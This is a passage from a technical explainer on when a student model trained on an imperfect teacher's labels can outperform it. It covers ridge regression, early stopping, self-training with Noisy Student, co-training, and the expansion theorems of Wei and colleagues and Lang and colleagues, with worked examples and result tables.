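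The assumptions explain the first of these conditions. Moniri and Hassani draw the true coefficients at random from a normal distribution. Ridge regression with the right penalty then gives the most accurate estimate, on average, that is possible from the teacher's labelled examples. The student receives no other information about the true coefficients, so it can't improve on a teacher that already uses the right penalty. It can improve on a teacher that uses a worse one, but training the teacher with the right penalty would have improved accuracy at least as much.

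Moniri and Hassani also study a student whose penalty is lighter on some inputs than on others. If the less penalized inputs are the ones that matter for the task, the student can outperform even a perfectly tuned teacher. They suggest that a student could get this advantage from a more suitable architecture or better pretraining. In either case, the student has knowledge that an identical copy of the teacher would not have.

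### Stopping before the student learns the errors

Stopping training early can also leave a student with less of its teacher's noise. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, proved a result of this kind for a small neural network. Their student has more capacity than its teacher, but the result still shows clearly what happens to wrong labels during training.

Their artificial examples contain an easy signal, a hard signal or both, along with noise. The teacher is a linear network that can learn only the easy signals, so it guesses when an example has only a hard one. In their simulation, 30% of the examples had only a hard signal, and the teacher was right 85.1% of the time overall. The student is a nonlinear network that can learn both types. It learns the hard signals mainly from examples that have both, because the teacher uses the easy signal to label these correctly.

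If the student has plenty of examples, it reaches an early point in training where it predicts the true label for every training example, including those the teacher labelled wrongly. In the simulation with 20,000 teacher-labelled examples, its accuracy on new examples was almost perfect in this phase. But as training continued, the student matched more of the teacher's labels and became less accurate on new examples. In these experiments, Oh and colleagues often saw the student end up about as accurate as the teacher, or worse.

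Oh and colleagues proved the early success but not the later decline. They explain the decline in the same way as in the cat photograph example. Once the student is confident about the correctly labelled examples, they have little effect on its training, and the wrongly labelled examples with hard signals can have more influence than they do. The student then begins to unlearn the hard signals.

Geng, Hansen and Li (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization is Nearly Inevitable (in Linear Models)*, found a related effect for logistic regression, a linear method for classification. According to Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, this effect also depends on stopping training before the student has fully converged. But if training stops too early, the student fails to learn things that its teacher had learned. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong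 Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses networks whose first layer is random and fixed. At any given stopping time, the student has almost finished learning some components of the target and has barely started on others.

Somebody therefore has to choose when to stop training, and the teacher's labels are a poor guide. In the simulation by Oh and colleagues, the student's agreement with those labels kept rising while the student got worse. Only a test with correct labels showed when the student's performance peaked, and people who rely on a model to label their data may not have such a test.

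### Too few labels and too many

Zeinalpour and Najafi asked whether a student can outperform its teacher without any of these advantages. Their teacher and student are the same kind of linear model, and both train without a penalty until they fit their labels perfectly. The student can still do better than the teacher, depending on how many examples the teacher labels for it.

The rent example shows the two ways to fail. The model has two coefficients, so the teacher's predictions for two different flats give the student two equations with two unknowns. The only solution is the teacher's own pair, 1 and 2. Two labels are therefore enough for the student to copy the teacher exactly, with the same error of 4.

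With only one flat, infinitely many pairs of coefficients fit. The training method in this theory produces the pair with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose the flat is 3 units larger than average and 1 unit further from a letterbox, so the teacher predicts 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. The smallest coefficients that give 5 are 1.5 for size and 0.5 for the letterbox. Their error is 9 × 0.5² + 0.5² = 2.5, which is lower than the teacher's. But this flat was a lucky choice. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, the student's average error over all possible flats is 5.5, so one label is usually too few.

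Models with hundreds of coefficients have a much wider range of label counts between too few to learn from and enough to copy the teacher exactly. Zeinalpour and Najafi simulated a model with 400 inputs, whose variances fall steeply from the first to the last. The teacher fitted 200 noisy labels. In one setting, students with fewer than about 17 teacher-labelled examples did worse than the teacher because they missed too much of what it had learned. Students with more examples did better than the teacher, but their advantage faded as the number approached 400, where the student becomes an exact copy.

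In between, the student can reproduce only part of the teacher, and on average it keeps a larger fraction of a coefficient when the input varies more. The ridge penalty in the rent example filters coefficients in the same way. If all the inputs had the same variance, the student would keep the same fraction of every coefficient, signal and noise alike, and Zeinalpour and Najafi conclude that it couldn't outperform the teacher without an explicit penalty.

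The favourable range can have a gap. With more noise and variances that fall off even faster, students did better than the teacher with one or two labels, worse with three to 29, and better again with 30 or more.

In this example, the student outperforms its teacher without more capacity, a penalty or early stopping. But the teacher fits all of its noisy labels exactly, which is as little regularization as a teacher can have. The result is therefore consistent with Moniri and Hassani's conclusion that a student can improve on its teacher because the teacher is overfitted. Here, the shortage of labels takes the place of the penalty.

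Zeinalpour and Najafi also studied a teacher and a student that use different random features of the data. In that case, the student can outperform its teacher only if it has more features. One of their simulations used 400 inputs, of which 20 mattered, with 16 features for the teacher and 320 for the student. For this case, their formulas predict that the student will outperform the teacher with between about 45 and 143 labels, and again with more than about 650. So a large number of labels isn't always harmful. With only 320 features, the student can't reproduce every possible rule on 400 inputs, and that limit filters out some of the teacher's error even when labels are plentiful.

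Oh and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall with neural networks. In their artificial data, a student with 75 labels fitted all of them but did no better than its teacher, while one with 2,000 labels outperformed the teacher even after long training. They then built a harder task from the MNIST digits. Each example consisted of two digits side by side, both even or both odd, and the networks had to say which. The digits from 4 to 9 were so faint that they had only 2% of their normal brightness, and random noise covered the borders. The teacher was a simple network trained on 500 correct labels. The student was a convolutional network, which trained for 300 passes through the teacher's labels. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs:

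| Teacher-labelled examples | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06% | 84.62% |
| 1,000 | 85.93% | 88.34% |
| 1,500 | 86.42% | 88.46% |
| 2,000 | 86.69% | 87.44% |
| 2,500 | 85.86% | 86.55% |

The student's advantage peaked at 2.4 percentage points and then dropped to 0.7. But the student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 4 points across runs, so five runs are too few to be sure that the advantage declined.

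For language models, the main evidence comes from *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025), which measured how a student's performance depends on its size, its teacher and the amount of teacher-labelled text. Zeinalpour and Najafi report that in this study, too, students eventually overfitted to their teachers as labels were added, and that a student's advantage over a weaker teacher shrank towards zero even if the student was much larger. They regard this as the first sign that their own result extends to large language models.

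The matching shapes are only weak evidence that the causes are the same. In the linear model, the student copies its teacher perfectly once it has as many labels as coefficients. A language model has billions of coefficients, and nobody has shown which quantity would set that threshold. A developer therefore can't use the theory to judge whether 10,000 revisions are too many.

A student can benefit from a teacher of its own size, at least in pretraining. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) trained teachers and students of several sizes on 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. Distillation from a teacher of the same size improved every performance measure for every size of student. However, a student in distillation normally learns from the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens. A student that trains on revisions gets only the words the teacher wrote, which carry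 much less information about what the teacher has learned.

### What carries over to one pass of fine-tuning

Apart from the two studies of language models, these results are about linear models and small networks. The usual argument for applying them to fine-tuning is that fine-tuning changes a model only slightly. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* explains that a network behaves approximately like a linear model if its weights stay close to their starting values. The inputs of this linear model are features that describe how the network's output would respond to small changes in each weight. Moniri and Hassani use the same approximation for their linear results. But they warn that fine-tuning can change the network's internal representations, and note that Burns and colleagues got much larger gains when they let the representations change than when they trained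 only the last layer.

Where the approximation holds, shrinkage helps only if it moves the student towards the right answer. In the rent example, the student's coefficients shrank towards zero, which helped because the correct coefficient for the letterbox was zero. In fine-tuning, a short or cautious training run leaves the student close to its starting checkpoint, so the student can filter out a teacher's error only if that checkpoint was closer to the right answer on that point than the teacher was.

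This condition is hard for self-revisions to meet. Bai and colleagues' student still had to learn to behave as an assistant, so less training would mostly have made it a worse one. If they had started from the helpful model instead, less training would have kept the student closer to that model's drafts. That would help where the critique made an answer worse, as with the grocery-store reply that lost its mention of the law, but it would lose part of the improvement where the critique made an answer better.

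The results on early learning carry over more easily. In a single pass, the student trains on each example once, so it can't memorise the exceptions through repetition. The students of Oh and colleagues made thousands of passes through their artificial data, and the decline came late. One pass therefore protects fairly well against isolated errors, such as a single critique that misreads a question. It protects less well in the data of Bai and colleagues, because the student trained four times on any mistake that survived from the first revision to the fourth.

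Training for only one pass does not keep the student from learning errors that many examples share, such as the strings of emojis in Zhang's revisions. These errors form a simple pattern that recurs throughout the training set, and networks learn such patterns first.

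## Expansion and separation in the theory of self-training

A student can sometimes correct an error that many examples share, provided its training makes it give similar inputs the same answer. In the earlier example, the teacher labels 70% of small dogs "cat" and everything else correctly. A student that treats small dogs as a separate group will call all of them cats. But dogs come in every size, and a picture of a small dog may differ very little from a picture of a slightly larger one, which has the right label. If the student has to give both pictures the same answer, calling small dogs cats will contradict many correct labels.

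### Noisy Student

In this kind of self-training, a teacher first labels new inputs. The experimenter then perturbs the inputs in ways that shouldn't change the answer, for example by shifting a photograph or changing its brightness. Finally, the student trains to give each perturbed input the label that the teacher gave the original. Since many versions of a photograph share one label, the student learns to label them consistently as well as to match its teacher.

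*Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) reports a record accuracy of 88.4% on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, using a method of this type called Noisy Student. The first teacher learned only from labelled images and was 85.0% accurate. From a collection of 300 million images, Xie and colleagues selected up to 130,000 per class for it to label, using only those on which a smaller network was more than 30% confident. The teacher labelled undistorted images, while the student trained on distorted versions with random parts of its network inactive. The student also trained on the original labelled images.

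This first student was larger than its teacher and reached 87.6% accuracy. It then became the teacher of a second student, which reached 88.1%, and the third student reached 88.4%. The same large network reached only 85.5% when trained on the labelled images alone, so most of the gain came from self-training rather than the network's size. Xie and colleagues also ran a single round in which teacher and student had the same architecture, and accuracy rose by about 0.8 percentage points for each of the eight network sizes they tried.

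They also removed the perturbations step by step, though only for the images with pseudolabels. Teacher and student again had the same architecture:

| | 1.3 million unlabelled images | 130 million unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Student, all perturbations | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| Student, no image distortions | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| Student, no perturbations | 83.2% | 84.3% |

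With the smaller collection, the gain disappeared. With the larger one, 0.3 of the 1.1 points remained, which Xie and colleagues tentatively attribute to randomness in training. They used the teacher's full probabilities as labels, so a student that reproduced those probabilities exactly would have had nothing more to learn from the unlabelled images. Perturbations give the student something to learn, because it has to match the teacher's answer from a degraded image.

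The larger experiment doesn't fit well with another possible explanation, that the perturbations help by preventing overfitting. When Xie and colleagues removed them, the student matched its pseudolabels only slightly better, so it hadn't been close to memorising them. The method works best when only the student is perturbed. Perturbing the teacher as well lowered the student's accuracy from 85.1% to 84.4%.

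### Confirmation bias

Self-training can also entrench a model's mistakes. Suppose a model trains only on labels it has assigned with at least 80% confidence. It gives a few small dogs an 85% probability of being cats, and most other small dogs 60%. Only the first group passes the threshold, but training on it raises the probability for the others to, say, 82%, so they pass in the next round with the same wrong label. The model has become more confident without any new evidence, which researchers call confirmation bias.

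Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that image classifiers overfit to their own wrong pseudolabels unless something counteracts this confirmation bias. Training on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels helped, as did including a minimum number of human-labelled images in every batch. According to *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022), the bias is worse with fewer human labels, and its severity depends on how accurate the pseudolabels are early in training.

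Raising the confidence threshold does not reliably solve the problem. Amini and colleagues point out that when a model is first trained on few labels, its confidence estimates may be biased. Xie and colleagues reduced the problem by using a fully trained teacher. In many competing methods, the model labels data while it is still being trained, so its early labels are poor.

### Two models that teach each other

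An older approach, called co-training, gives each model a teacher that makes different mistakes. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) considers how to find the home pages of university teachers on the web. One model reads only the text of a page, and the other reads only the words in links to it. A link with the words "my advisor" probably leads to a teacher's home page, so the link model can label that page for the text model. The text model may then learn that the phrase "research interests" suggests such a page, and label pages whose links were uninformative.

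They proved that the two models can start from a weak first guess and reach any desired accuracy using only unlabelled pages. The proof assumes that each view, text or links, is sufficient to classify a page, and that the two views are independent among pages of the same class. Because of this independence, the link model's errors are unrelated to the pages' text within each class, so they act as random label noise for the text model and average out.

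Blum and Mitchell also showed that Yarowsky's work on the two senses of "plant" fits this scheme. One view is the document containing the word, since the word nearly always keeps one meaning throughout a document. The other view is the surrounding words. A label can spread from one occurrence to the word's other occurrences in that document, and from there to other documents with similar phrases.

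*Co-Training and Expansion* (Balcan, Blum and Yang, 2005) replaced independence, a very strong assumption, with a much weaker one called expansion. It applies to the true faculty pages. For any set of these pages that the link model recognises with confidence, and any set that the text model recognises with confidence, the share of pages in exactly one set must be at least ε times the share in both or the share in neither, whichever is smaller. Pages that only one model recognises are useful because its labels for them can train the other model. Without such pages co-training would stall, so some form of expansion is close to necessary.

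In one of their examples, the pages fall into clusters in each view, and each text cluster occurs with only three link clusters. Under independence, each text cluster would occur with all the link clusters of its class, so one cluster that the text model labels confidently could give the link model labels for almost the whole class in one round. With only three connections per cluster, labels spread more slowly, so the models need repeated rounds.

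Labels can spread in this way whether they are right or wrong. Balcan and colleagues therefore assumed that neither model is ever confident and wrong. They also roughly analysed the case where the two views sometimes point to different classes. In that case, the models at first recognise more and more pages, while the share of those pages that are labelled correctly falls slowly. Once the models have covered most of the class, that share starts to fall quickly.

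### Neighbourhood, expansion and separation

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022) dropped the assumption that confident labels are right and replaced the two views with an input and its neighbours. Its theory needs four definitions.

The experimenter chooses a small distance *r* and a set of transformations that shouldn't change the right answer. For an input *x*, the set *B*(*x*) contains every point within distance *r* of some transformed version of *x*.

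Two inputs are neighbours if these sets overlap, so that a slightly altered version of one is also a slightly altered version of the other. The neighbourhood of *x* is

*N*(*x*) = {*x*′ : *B*(*x*) ∩ *B*(*x*′) ≠ ∅},

and the neighbourhood *N*(*V*) of a set *V* contains the neighbours of all its members.

A class satisfies (*a*, *c*)-expansion if every set *V* that makes up at most a fraction *a* of the class has

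*P*(*N*(*V*)) ≥ min(*cP*(*V*), 1),

where *P* measures shares of that class. For example, (0.1, 6)-expansion means that any 5% of the dogs must have neighbours among at least 30% of the dogs. The data as a whole satisfy the condition if every class does.

Classes are well separated if the right answer changes somewhere within *B*(*x*) for only a small fraction *m* of inputs *x*. A student's inconsistency is the fraction of inputs for which its own answer changes somewhere within *B*(*x*). In both cases, an input counts if even one altered version has a different answer, though later work relaxes this.

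### Expansion in a cloud of points

The simplest example in Wei and colleagues is a mixture of Gaussians. Each class is a cloud of points in *d* dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1/√*d* in every direction. There are no transformations, and *r* is 1/(2√*d*), so two points are neighbours if they are at most one standard deviation apart.

Among sets of a given size, the one that expands least is everything on one side of a flat cut. If the cut runs through the centre, the set contains half of the class. Its neighbourhood extends one standard deviation past the centre and contains 84% of the class, which is 1.68 times as much. Smaller sets expand by a larger factor, so the class satisfies (0.5, 1.5)-expansion. If *r* is three times as large, a set with 16% of the class has a neighbourhood with almost 98%, and the class satisfies (0.16, 6)-expansion.

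A larger *r* also weakens the separation between classes. If the centres of two clouds are six standard deviations apart, tripling *r* raises *m* from 0.6% to 6.7%. At eight standard deviations, *m* rises only from 0.02% to 0.6%. Any choice of neighbourhood involves this trade-off, because the changes that connect examples within a class can also lead out of it.

Expansion here is a property of all the points that could occur, not of a training sample. With 10,000 dimensions, neighbours are at most 0.01 apart, but two points drawn at random from the same class are typically about 1.4 apart. So in any sample of realistic size, no two examples would be neighbours, and labels could not spread between them. A method that only copies labels between nearby examples would need a sample whose size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

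A neural network can succeed with far less data because it doesn't store its answer for each point separately. If it learns to be consistent around the training examples, it will usually also be consistent around new ones. The correct labels can then affect its answers for inputs that lie between the training examples, even though it wasn't trained on those inputs. Wei and colleagues prove a version of their result for finite samples, in which the additional error shrinks with the square root of the number of unlabelled examples. This error is larger for networks with larger weights, and smaller for networks whose answers stay the same under larger disturbances to their inputs and internal layers.

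### The theorem

Let *e* be the teacher's error rate, and let *a* be the largest share of any one class that the teacher mislabels. The theorem assumes that

- *a* is less than one third,
- sets up to that size expand by a factor of more than 3, and
- separation fails on a fraction *m* of inputs.

In the formulas, *c* is the smaller of the expansion factor and 1/*a*. It can't exceed 1/*a* because a group with 20% of a class, for instance, can't have a neighbourhood more than five times its size.

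The student minimises a weighted sum of its disagreement with the teacher and its inconsistency:

score = (*c* + 1)/(*c* − 1) × disagreement + 2*c*/(*c* − 1) × inconsistency.

For any student with the lowest possible score, Wei and colleagues prove that

student's error ≤ 2/(*c* − 1) × *e* + 2*c*/(*c* − 1) × *m*.

The theorem applies whether or not the teacher's errors are random. The teacher can be a fixed rule that always makes the same mistakes, the case Lang and colleagues thought the theory of random noise could not cover.

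### Why keeping an error costs more than correcting it

The idea of the proof is easiest to follow with perfect separation and a completely consistent student. Suppose the teacher labels 100 of 1,000 dog photographs "cat", and the expansion factor is 6. A perfect student labels all 1,000 "dog", so it disagrees with 100 of the teacher's labels.

Suppose a student keeps 30 of the wrong labels and corrects the other 70. By expansion, the 30 photographs have a neighbourhood of at least 180 dogs. No more than 100 of these can have wrong labels, so at least 80 have right ones. The student is consistent, so it must also call those 80 dogs cats. It therefore disagrees with at least 150 labels, 80 right and 70 wrong, so its score is worse than the perfect student's.

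In general, a student that keeps *v* of the wrong labels disagrees with at least 6*v* − 100 right labels and 100 − *v* wrong ones, for a total of at least 5*v*. The perfect student disagrees with 100 labels, so a student that disagrees with no more than that can keep at most 20 errors. Because it corrects at least 80 labels, it can make at most 20 new errors on photographs that had the right label. The student is therefore wrong on at most 40 photographs, compared with the teacher's 100. This is the theorem's factor of 2/(*c* − 1), which equals 0.4 for *c* = 6.

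The full proof allows for some inconsistency. Wei and colleagues show that every student's true error is at most its score minus *e*. The perfect student disagrees with the teacher on a fraction *e* of inputs and is inconsistent on a fraction *m*, so its score is (*c* + 1)/(*c* − 1) × *e* + 2*c*/(*c* − 1) × *m*. The best student's score can't be higher than this, and subtracting *e* gives the theorem's bound on the best student's true error.

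The same inequality explains why the student doesn't copy its teacher. A copy always agrees with the teacher's labels, but its true error is *e*, so its score must be at least 2*e*, or 20% if the teacher's error is 10%. With the same teacher error, *c* = 6 and perfect separation, a perfect student scores 14%. The copy scores worse because its mistakes have so many correctly labelled neighbours that its predictions must be inconsistent on some of them.

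### When the theorem guarantees a gain

For *c* = 6, the bound is 0.4*e* + 2.4*m*. If the teacher's error is 10% and separation fails on 1% of inputs, the student's error is at most 4% + 2.4% = 6.4%. If separation fails on 3%, the bound rises to 4% + 7.2% = 11.2%. The student may still do better than the teacher, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

The student is certain to improve if the bound is below *e*:

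2/(*c* − 1) × *e* + 2*c*/(*c* − 1) × *m* < *e*.

Multiplying by *c* − 1 and collecting the terms in *e* gives

*e* > 2*cm*/(*c* − 3).

The denominator explains why the expansion factor must be above 3. For a teacher error of 10%, the bound varies as follows:

| Expansion factor *c* | *m* = 0 | *m* = 1% | *m* = 3% | Teacher error needed for a gain if *m* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.7% | 9.3% | 14.7% | above 8% |
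| 6 | 4.0% | 6.4% | 11.2% | above 4% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 4.4% | 8.9% | above 2.9% |

The last row is possible only if the teacher mislabels exactly 10% of every class. It is hard to guarantee that a student will improve on a very accurate teacher, because the term for poor separation does not shrink as the teacher makes fewer errors.

The teacher also can't be too inaccurate. Since *c* can't exceed 1/*a*, and *a* is at least as large as *e*, the teacher's error can't exceed 1/*c*. For *c* = 6, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the teacher's error is above 4*m* but no higher than 16.7%, which is possible only if *m* is below about 4.2%. Every other value of *c* requires *m* to be even smaller. So if separation fails on more than about 4.2% of inputs, the theorem can't guarantee an improvement for any teacher.

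Wei and colleagues need weaker expansion when no pseudolabels can mislead the student. If sets containing up to half of a class expand by any factor above 1, a consistent student that predicts every class often enough can find the true classes, but not which label belongs to each. With a factor of 1.5, as in the first Gaussian example, its error is at most 3*m*.

### An isolated group of errors

The example of the small dogs shows how much the bound depends on expansion. Suppose half of all the photographs are of dogs. The teacher's overall error is 7%, so it mislabels 14% of the dogs. With *c* = 6 and *m* = 0.5%, the bound on the student's error is 2.8% + 1.2% = 4%. A student that calls all small dogs cats has an error of 10%, well above this bound.

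But an expansion factor of 6 is demanding, because it requires at least 84% of all dogs to be neighbours of the mislabelled small dogs. It isn't enough by itself that small dogs resemble slightly larger ones, because only direct neighbours count.

Suppose instead that the small dogs appear only in studio portraits, and that no small change turns such a portrait into a picture of any other dog. The mislabelled portraits then have neighbours only among the small dogs, so their expansion factor is at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4. If slight changes connect all the portraits with each other, a consistent student must give them all the same label. Calling them all dogs contradicts the labels of 7% of the photographs, while calling them all cats contradicts only 3%. The student therefore labels them all cats, including those the teacher labelled correctly, and its error is 10%, compared with the teacher's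 7%.

An isolated group is harmless if the teacher labels it correctly. Wei and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem that requires only sets of mislabelled inputs to expand. This assumption is weaker, but an experimenter without correct labels can't identify those sets.

### Classes that touch

Poor separation can make a student worse even if its teacher is perfect. Suppose the task is to recognise handwritten digits, all equally common, and the transformations include rotation by any angle. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so the right answer changes within *B*(*x*) for every 6 and every 9, and *m* is at least 20%.

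With the weights for *c* = 6, a student that gets every digit right scores 2.4 × 20% = 48%, all of it for inconsistency. A student that calls every 9 a 6 is consistent but disagrees with a tenth of the labels, so it scores 1.4 × 10% = 14%. Training would favour the second student because its score is lower, even though it gets a tenth of the digits wrong and its teacher made no mistakes.

The experimenter can avoid this by allowing only small rotations. To set that limit, the experimenter must know which changes preserve the right answer, and for digits this is obvious. The limit also makes neighbourhoods smaller, which lowers the expansion factor.

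### A student without a consistency penalty

If training rewards only agreement with the teacher, a student that copies every label has the best possible score, and the theorem says nothing in its favour. In practice, such students often improve anyway. Wei and colleagues tested six pairs of image collections in which the teacher learned from one kind of image and then labelled another. For example, one teacher learned from MNIST's handwritten digits and labelled SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table gives accuracy on the second kind of image:

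| Teacher's training images → new images | Teacher | Student, labels only | Student, labels and consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → SVHN | 35.8% | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 57.3% | 60.7% | 79.8% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 85.4% | 92.3% | 97.6% |
| Synthetic digits → SVHN | 86.3% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| Synthetic traffic signs → real ones | 77.8% | 85.7% | 90.5% |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 58.7% | 62.0% | 62.3% |

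The consistency penalty improved all six results, by between 0.3 and 19.1 percentage points. But students without it were already 2.5 to 7.9 points more accurate than their teachers. Networks tend to make similar predictions for similar images even when training doesn't require it, and these students were also learning from a kind of image their teachers had not trained on. The students may also have benefited from early stopping, because Wei and colleagues report the best accuracy each network reached during training, which they could identify only because they had correct labels. Most of the figures come from a single run.

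Three of the teachers mislabelled more than 40% of the images, so each must have mislabelled more than a third of at least one class. The theorem doesn't apply to them, yet their students improved, so its conditions are sufficient for a gain but not necessary.

Training for consistency worked much less well without pseudolabels. Wei and colleagues trained networks to make consistent, confident predictions on the new images, with correct labels only for the old ones. In five of the six cases, these networks were less accurate than the original teacher. Although many of the pseudolabels were wrong, they gave the students information that consistency couldn't replace.

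### Looking for expansion in generated images

Measuring expansion directly would require every photograph that could occur. Wei and colleagues instead used BigGAN, a neural network that generates realistic images and can produce endless variations on them. They trained a classifier on generated images in ten broad classes, such as dogs, boats and fruit. It misclassified 6.26% of new generated images. For each of 2,000 other images, they searched the generator's output for a similar image that the classifier got wrong.

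They found one within a fixed distance for 20% of the images, so the neighbourhood of the classifier's mistakes was about 3.2 times as large as the set of mistakes itself. The paired images looked very similar. Wei and colleagues describe the distance as an average change of 0.024 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, but spread evenly over all the colour values of an image of that size, it comes to about 0.09 each, which is still small but less negligible.

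A factor of 3.2 is barely above the theorem's minimum. If *c* were 3.2, the theorem would guarantee only that self-training lowers the error from 6.26% to about 5.7%, and only if the classes never touched. If separation failed on more than about 0.2% of images, the theorem would not guarantee any improvement. When Wei and colleagues ran self-training with a consistency penalty and 10,000 new images per class, the error fell to 4.31%, a much larger improvement than this estimate of expansion can explain. The search may have missed some neighbours, in which case the true factor is higher.

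They also tested the new classifier on mislabelled images that the search had found, leaving out those almost identical to their starting points. It classified 67% correctly and did best on those closest to a correctly labelled neighbour. None of these images or their neighbours were in the self-training data. This is good evidence that correct labels can correct wrong ones nearby, including outside the training sample.

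The search result is weaker evidence that the theorem's conditions hold. Expansion requires every sufficiently small set in each class to have a large neighbourhood, but the search measured only one set, the classifier's mistakes in all ten classes together. It could easily have missed a small isolated group among them. The generator also turns gradual changes in its input into gradual changes in the picture, so its images may be connected by smooth transitions that real photographs lack.

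## Testing expansion on text

Wei and colleagues' theorem is hard to apply to text. It requires every small group of inputs in a class to expand, and it counts a student as inconsistent on an input if even one altered version gets a different answer. A film review has so many paraphrases that almost any classifier will label at least one of them differently. Lang and colleagues proved similar results under weaker conditions, then checked those conditions on real reviews.

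### Teachers that leave inputs unlabelled

The teacher is the two-word rule from the earlier example, based on "incredible" and "horrible". The rule gives no label when a review contains both words equally often or contains neither, which is the case for 94% of reviews.

A student can improve on such a teacher in two ways. In pseudolabel correction, it is more accurate than the teacher on the inputs the teacher labelled. In coverage expansion, it performs well on the inputs the teacher left unlabelled. Lang and colleagues prove a separate bound for each because the two don't always occur together. Wei and colleagues' theorem can cover both only if missing labels count as mistakes, which would require the teacher to label more than two thirds of each class.

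### What has to expand

For pseudolabel correction, the expansion that matters is between correctly and wrongly labelled inputs of the same class. Let *U* be the correctly labelled inputs that the student also gets right. The condition is

*P*(*N*(*U*) | wrongly labelled) > *c* × *P*(*U* | correctly labelled),

provided that *U* is not too small. For example, if the student is right on 90% of the correctly labelled negative reviews and *c* is 0.8, those reviews must have neighbours among more than 72% of the wrongly labelled negative ones. This *c* compares two shares and is at most 1, so it is on a different scale from the factor in Wei and colleagues' theorem, which had to be above 3.

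The condition also applies only to sets that a student of the chosen type could produce. If no such student can tell whether a review has an even number of letters, the set of reviews with an even number doesn't need to expand.

The student only needs to give the same answer on an input and most of its neighbours. An input is stable if the student's answer changes on at most a fraction η of its neighbours. If the answer changes on 2% of neighbours on average, then at most 20% of inputs are unstable at η = 10%.

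In exchange, the expansion has to be robust, meaning that the neighbourhood must stay large even after removing any links that make up a fraction η of the total weight. A link's weight is the product of the probabilities of the two inputs it joins. Without this requirement, all the links between correctly and incorrectly labelled inputs might run through a few rare paraphrases, and a student could treat those paraphrases differently and still count as stable.

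### The correction bound

Within one class, let *e* be the teacher's error rate on the inputs it labels, *D* the student's rate of disagreement with those labels, and *b* the share of the teacher's errors that the student corrects. Student and teacher are then both wrong on a fraction *B* = *e*(1 − *b*) of inputs. With two possible labels, the earlier formula *D* = *R* + *e* − 2*B* gives the student's true error:

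*R* = *D* + *e*(1 − 2*b*).

Without correct labels, nobody can observe *b*, but expansion provides a minimum for it. A fully stable student that is right on a share *g* of the correctly labelled inputs must also be right on at least *cg* of the wrongly labelled ones, because these have neighbours that it gets right. If the student fits the labels well enough, *g* is at least 3/4. Lang and colleagues' bound is then

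*R* ≤ *D* + *e*(1 − 3*c*/2) + 2*e*/(1 − 2*e*) × *u*,

where *u* is the fraction of inputs on which the student is not stable.

Ordinary training tries to reduce the first term. The second depends on expansion. Without expansion, it equals *e*, and the bound is just the student's disagreement with the teacher plus the teacher's own error. The second term becomes negative when *c* is above 2/3. The third term is a penalty for instability. If *u* is zero, the student is certain to be more accurate than its teacher when *D* is below 1.5*ce*. For example, suppose the teacher has 20% errors and the student disagrees with 20% of its labels. The student's error is then at most 13% if *c* = 0.9. If *c* = 0.5, the limit is 25%, which is higher than the teacher's error, so the bound doesn't guarantee a gain.

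A tighter version of the bound is also informative. For a fully stable student and *c* = 1, it becomes

*R* ≤ (*D* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*),

which is the earlier formula for random errors with two classes, solved for *R*. With full expansion, the mistakes of a fixed rule therefore do no more harm than coin tosses would. Lang and colleagues show that Blum and Mitchell's two independent views are a case of this kind.

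### Why one student copies and another corrects

As in the earlier example, a bag-of-words student classifies reviews by their individual words, so it can copy the rule exactly by relying on the rule's two words.

The other student is a linear classifier that uses SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that converts a text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the classifier can't easily give opposite labels to a review that calls a film "an incredible burden" and one that calls it "a horrible burden". Since most reviews like these have the right label, the easiest way to fit the data is to label both negative.

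Lang and colleagues trained both students on IMDb, a collection of film reviews with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. The rule labelled only about 1,500 of the training reviews. The table gives accuracy on the test reviews, averaged over five training runs for SentenceBERT:

| Test reviews | Share of all reviews | Two-word rule | Bag of words | SentenceBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, labelled by the rule | 4% | 89.5% | 89.5% | 95.5% |
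| Positive, labelled by the rule | 2% | 67.1% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Negative, not labelled | 46% | – | 100.0% | 85.8% |
| Positive, not labelled | 48% | – | 0.0% | 74.9% |

The bag-of-words student matched the rule's accuracy exactly on the reviews the rule labeled and called all the others negative, for an overall accuracy of 50.1%. It reached 84.9% when trained with correct labels for the whole training set, so it could learn the task. The SentenceBERT student reached 81.8% when trained on the rule's labels, compared with 89.4% on correct ones.

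Lang and colleagues decided when to stop training by checking the model's agreement with the rule's labels on held-out reviews. The gain therefore didn't depend on using correct labels to choose the stopping point, which is common in this field and which they say raises accuracy considerably.

### Measuring expansion between reviews

To estimate *c*, Lang and colleagues needed a correctly labelled neighbour for each wrongly labelled review. They first had a paraphrase model rewrite the review without either of the two words, so that "an incredible burden" might become "a burden". They then asked GPT-4 to paraphrase a sentence using the word that would produce the right label, as in "a horrible burden". They used a classifier trained on correct labels to discard paraphrases that seemed to change the reviewer's verdict.

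For a given student, the estimate of *c* is the share of wrongly labelled reviews whose new neighbour the student gets right, divided by the share of correctly labelled reviews it gets right. Finding the lowest value over all possible students is computationally intractable, so Lang and colleagues trained five students on different random subsets of the data and took the lowest of the five values.

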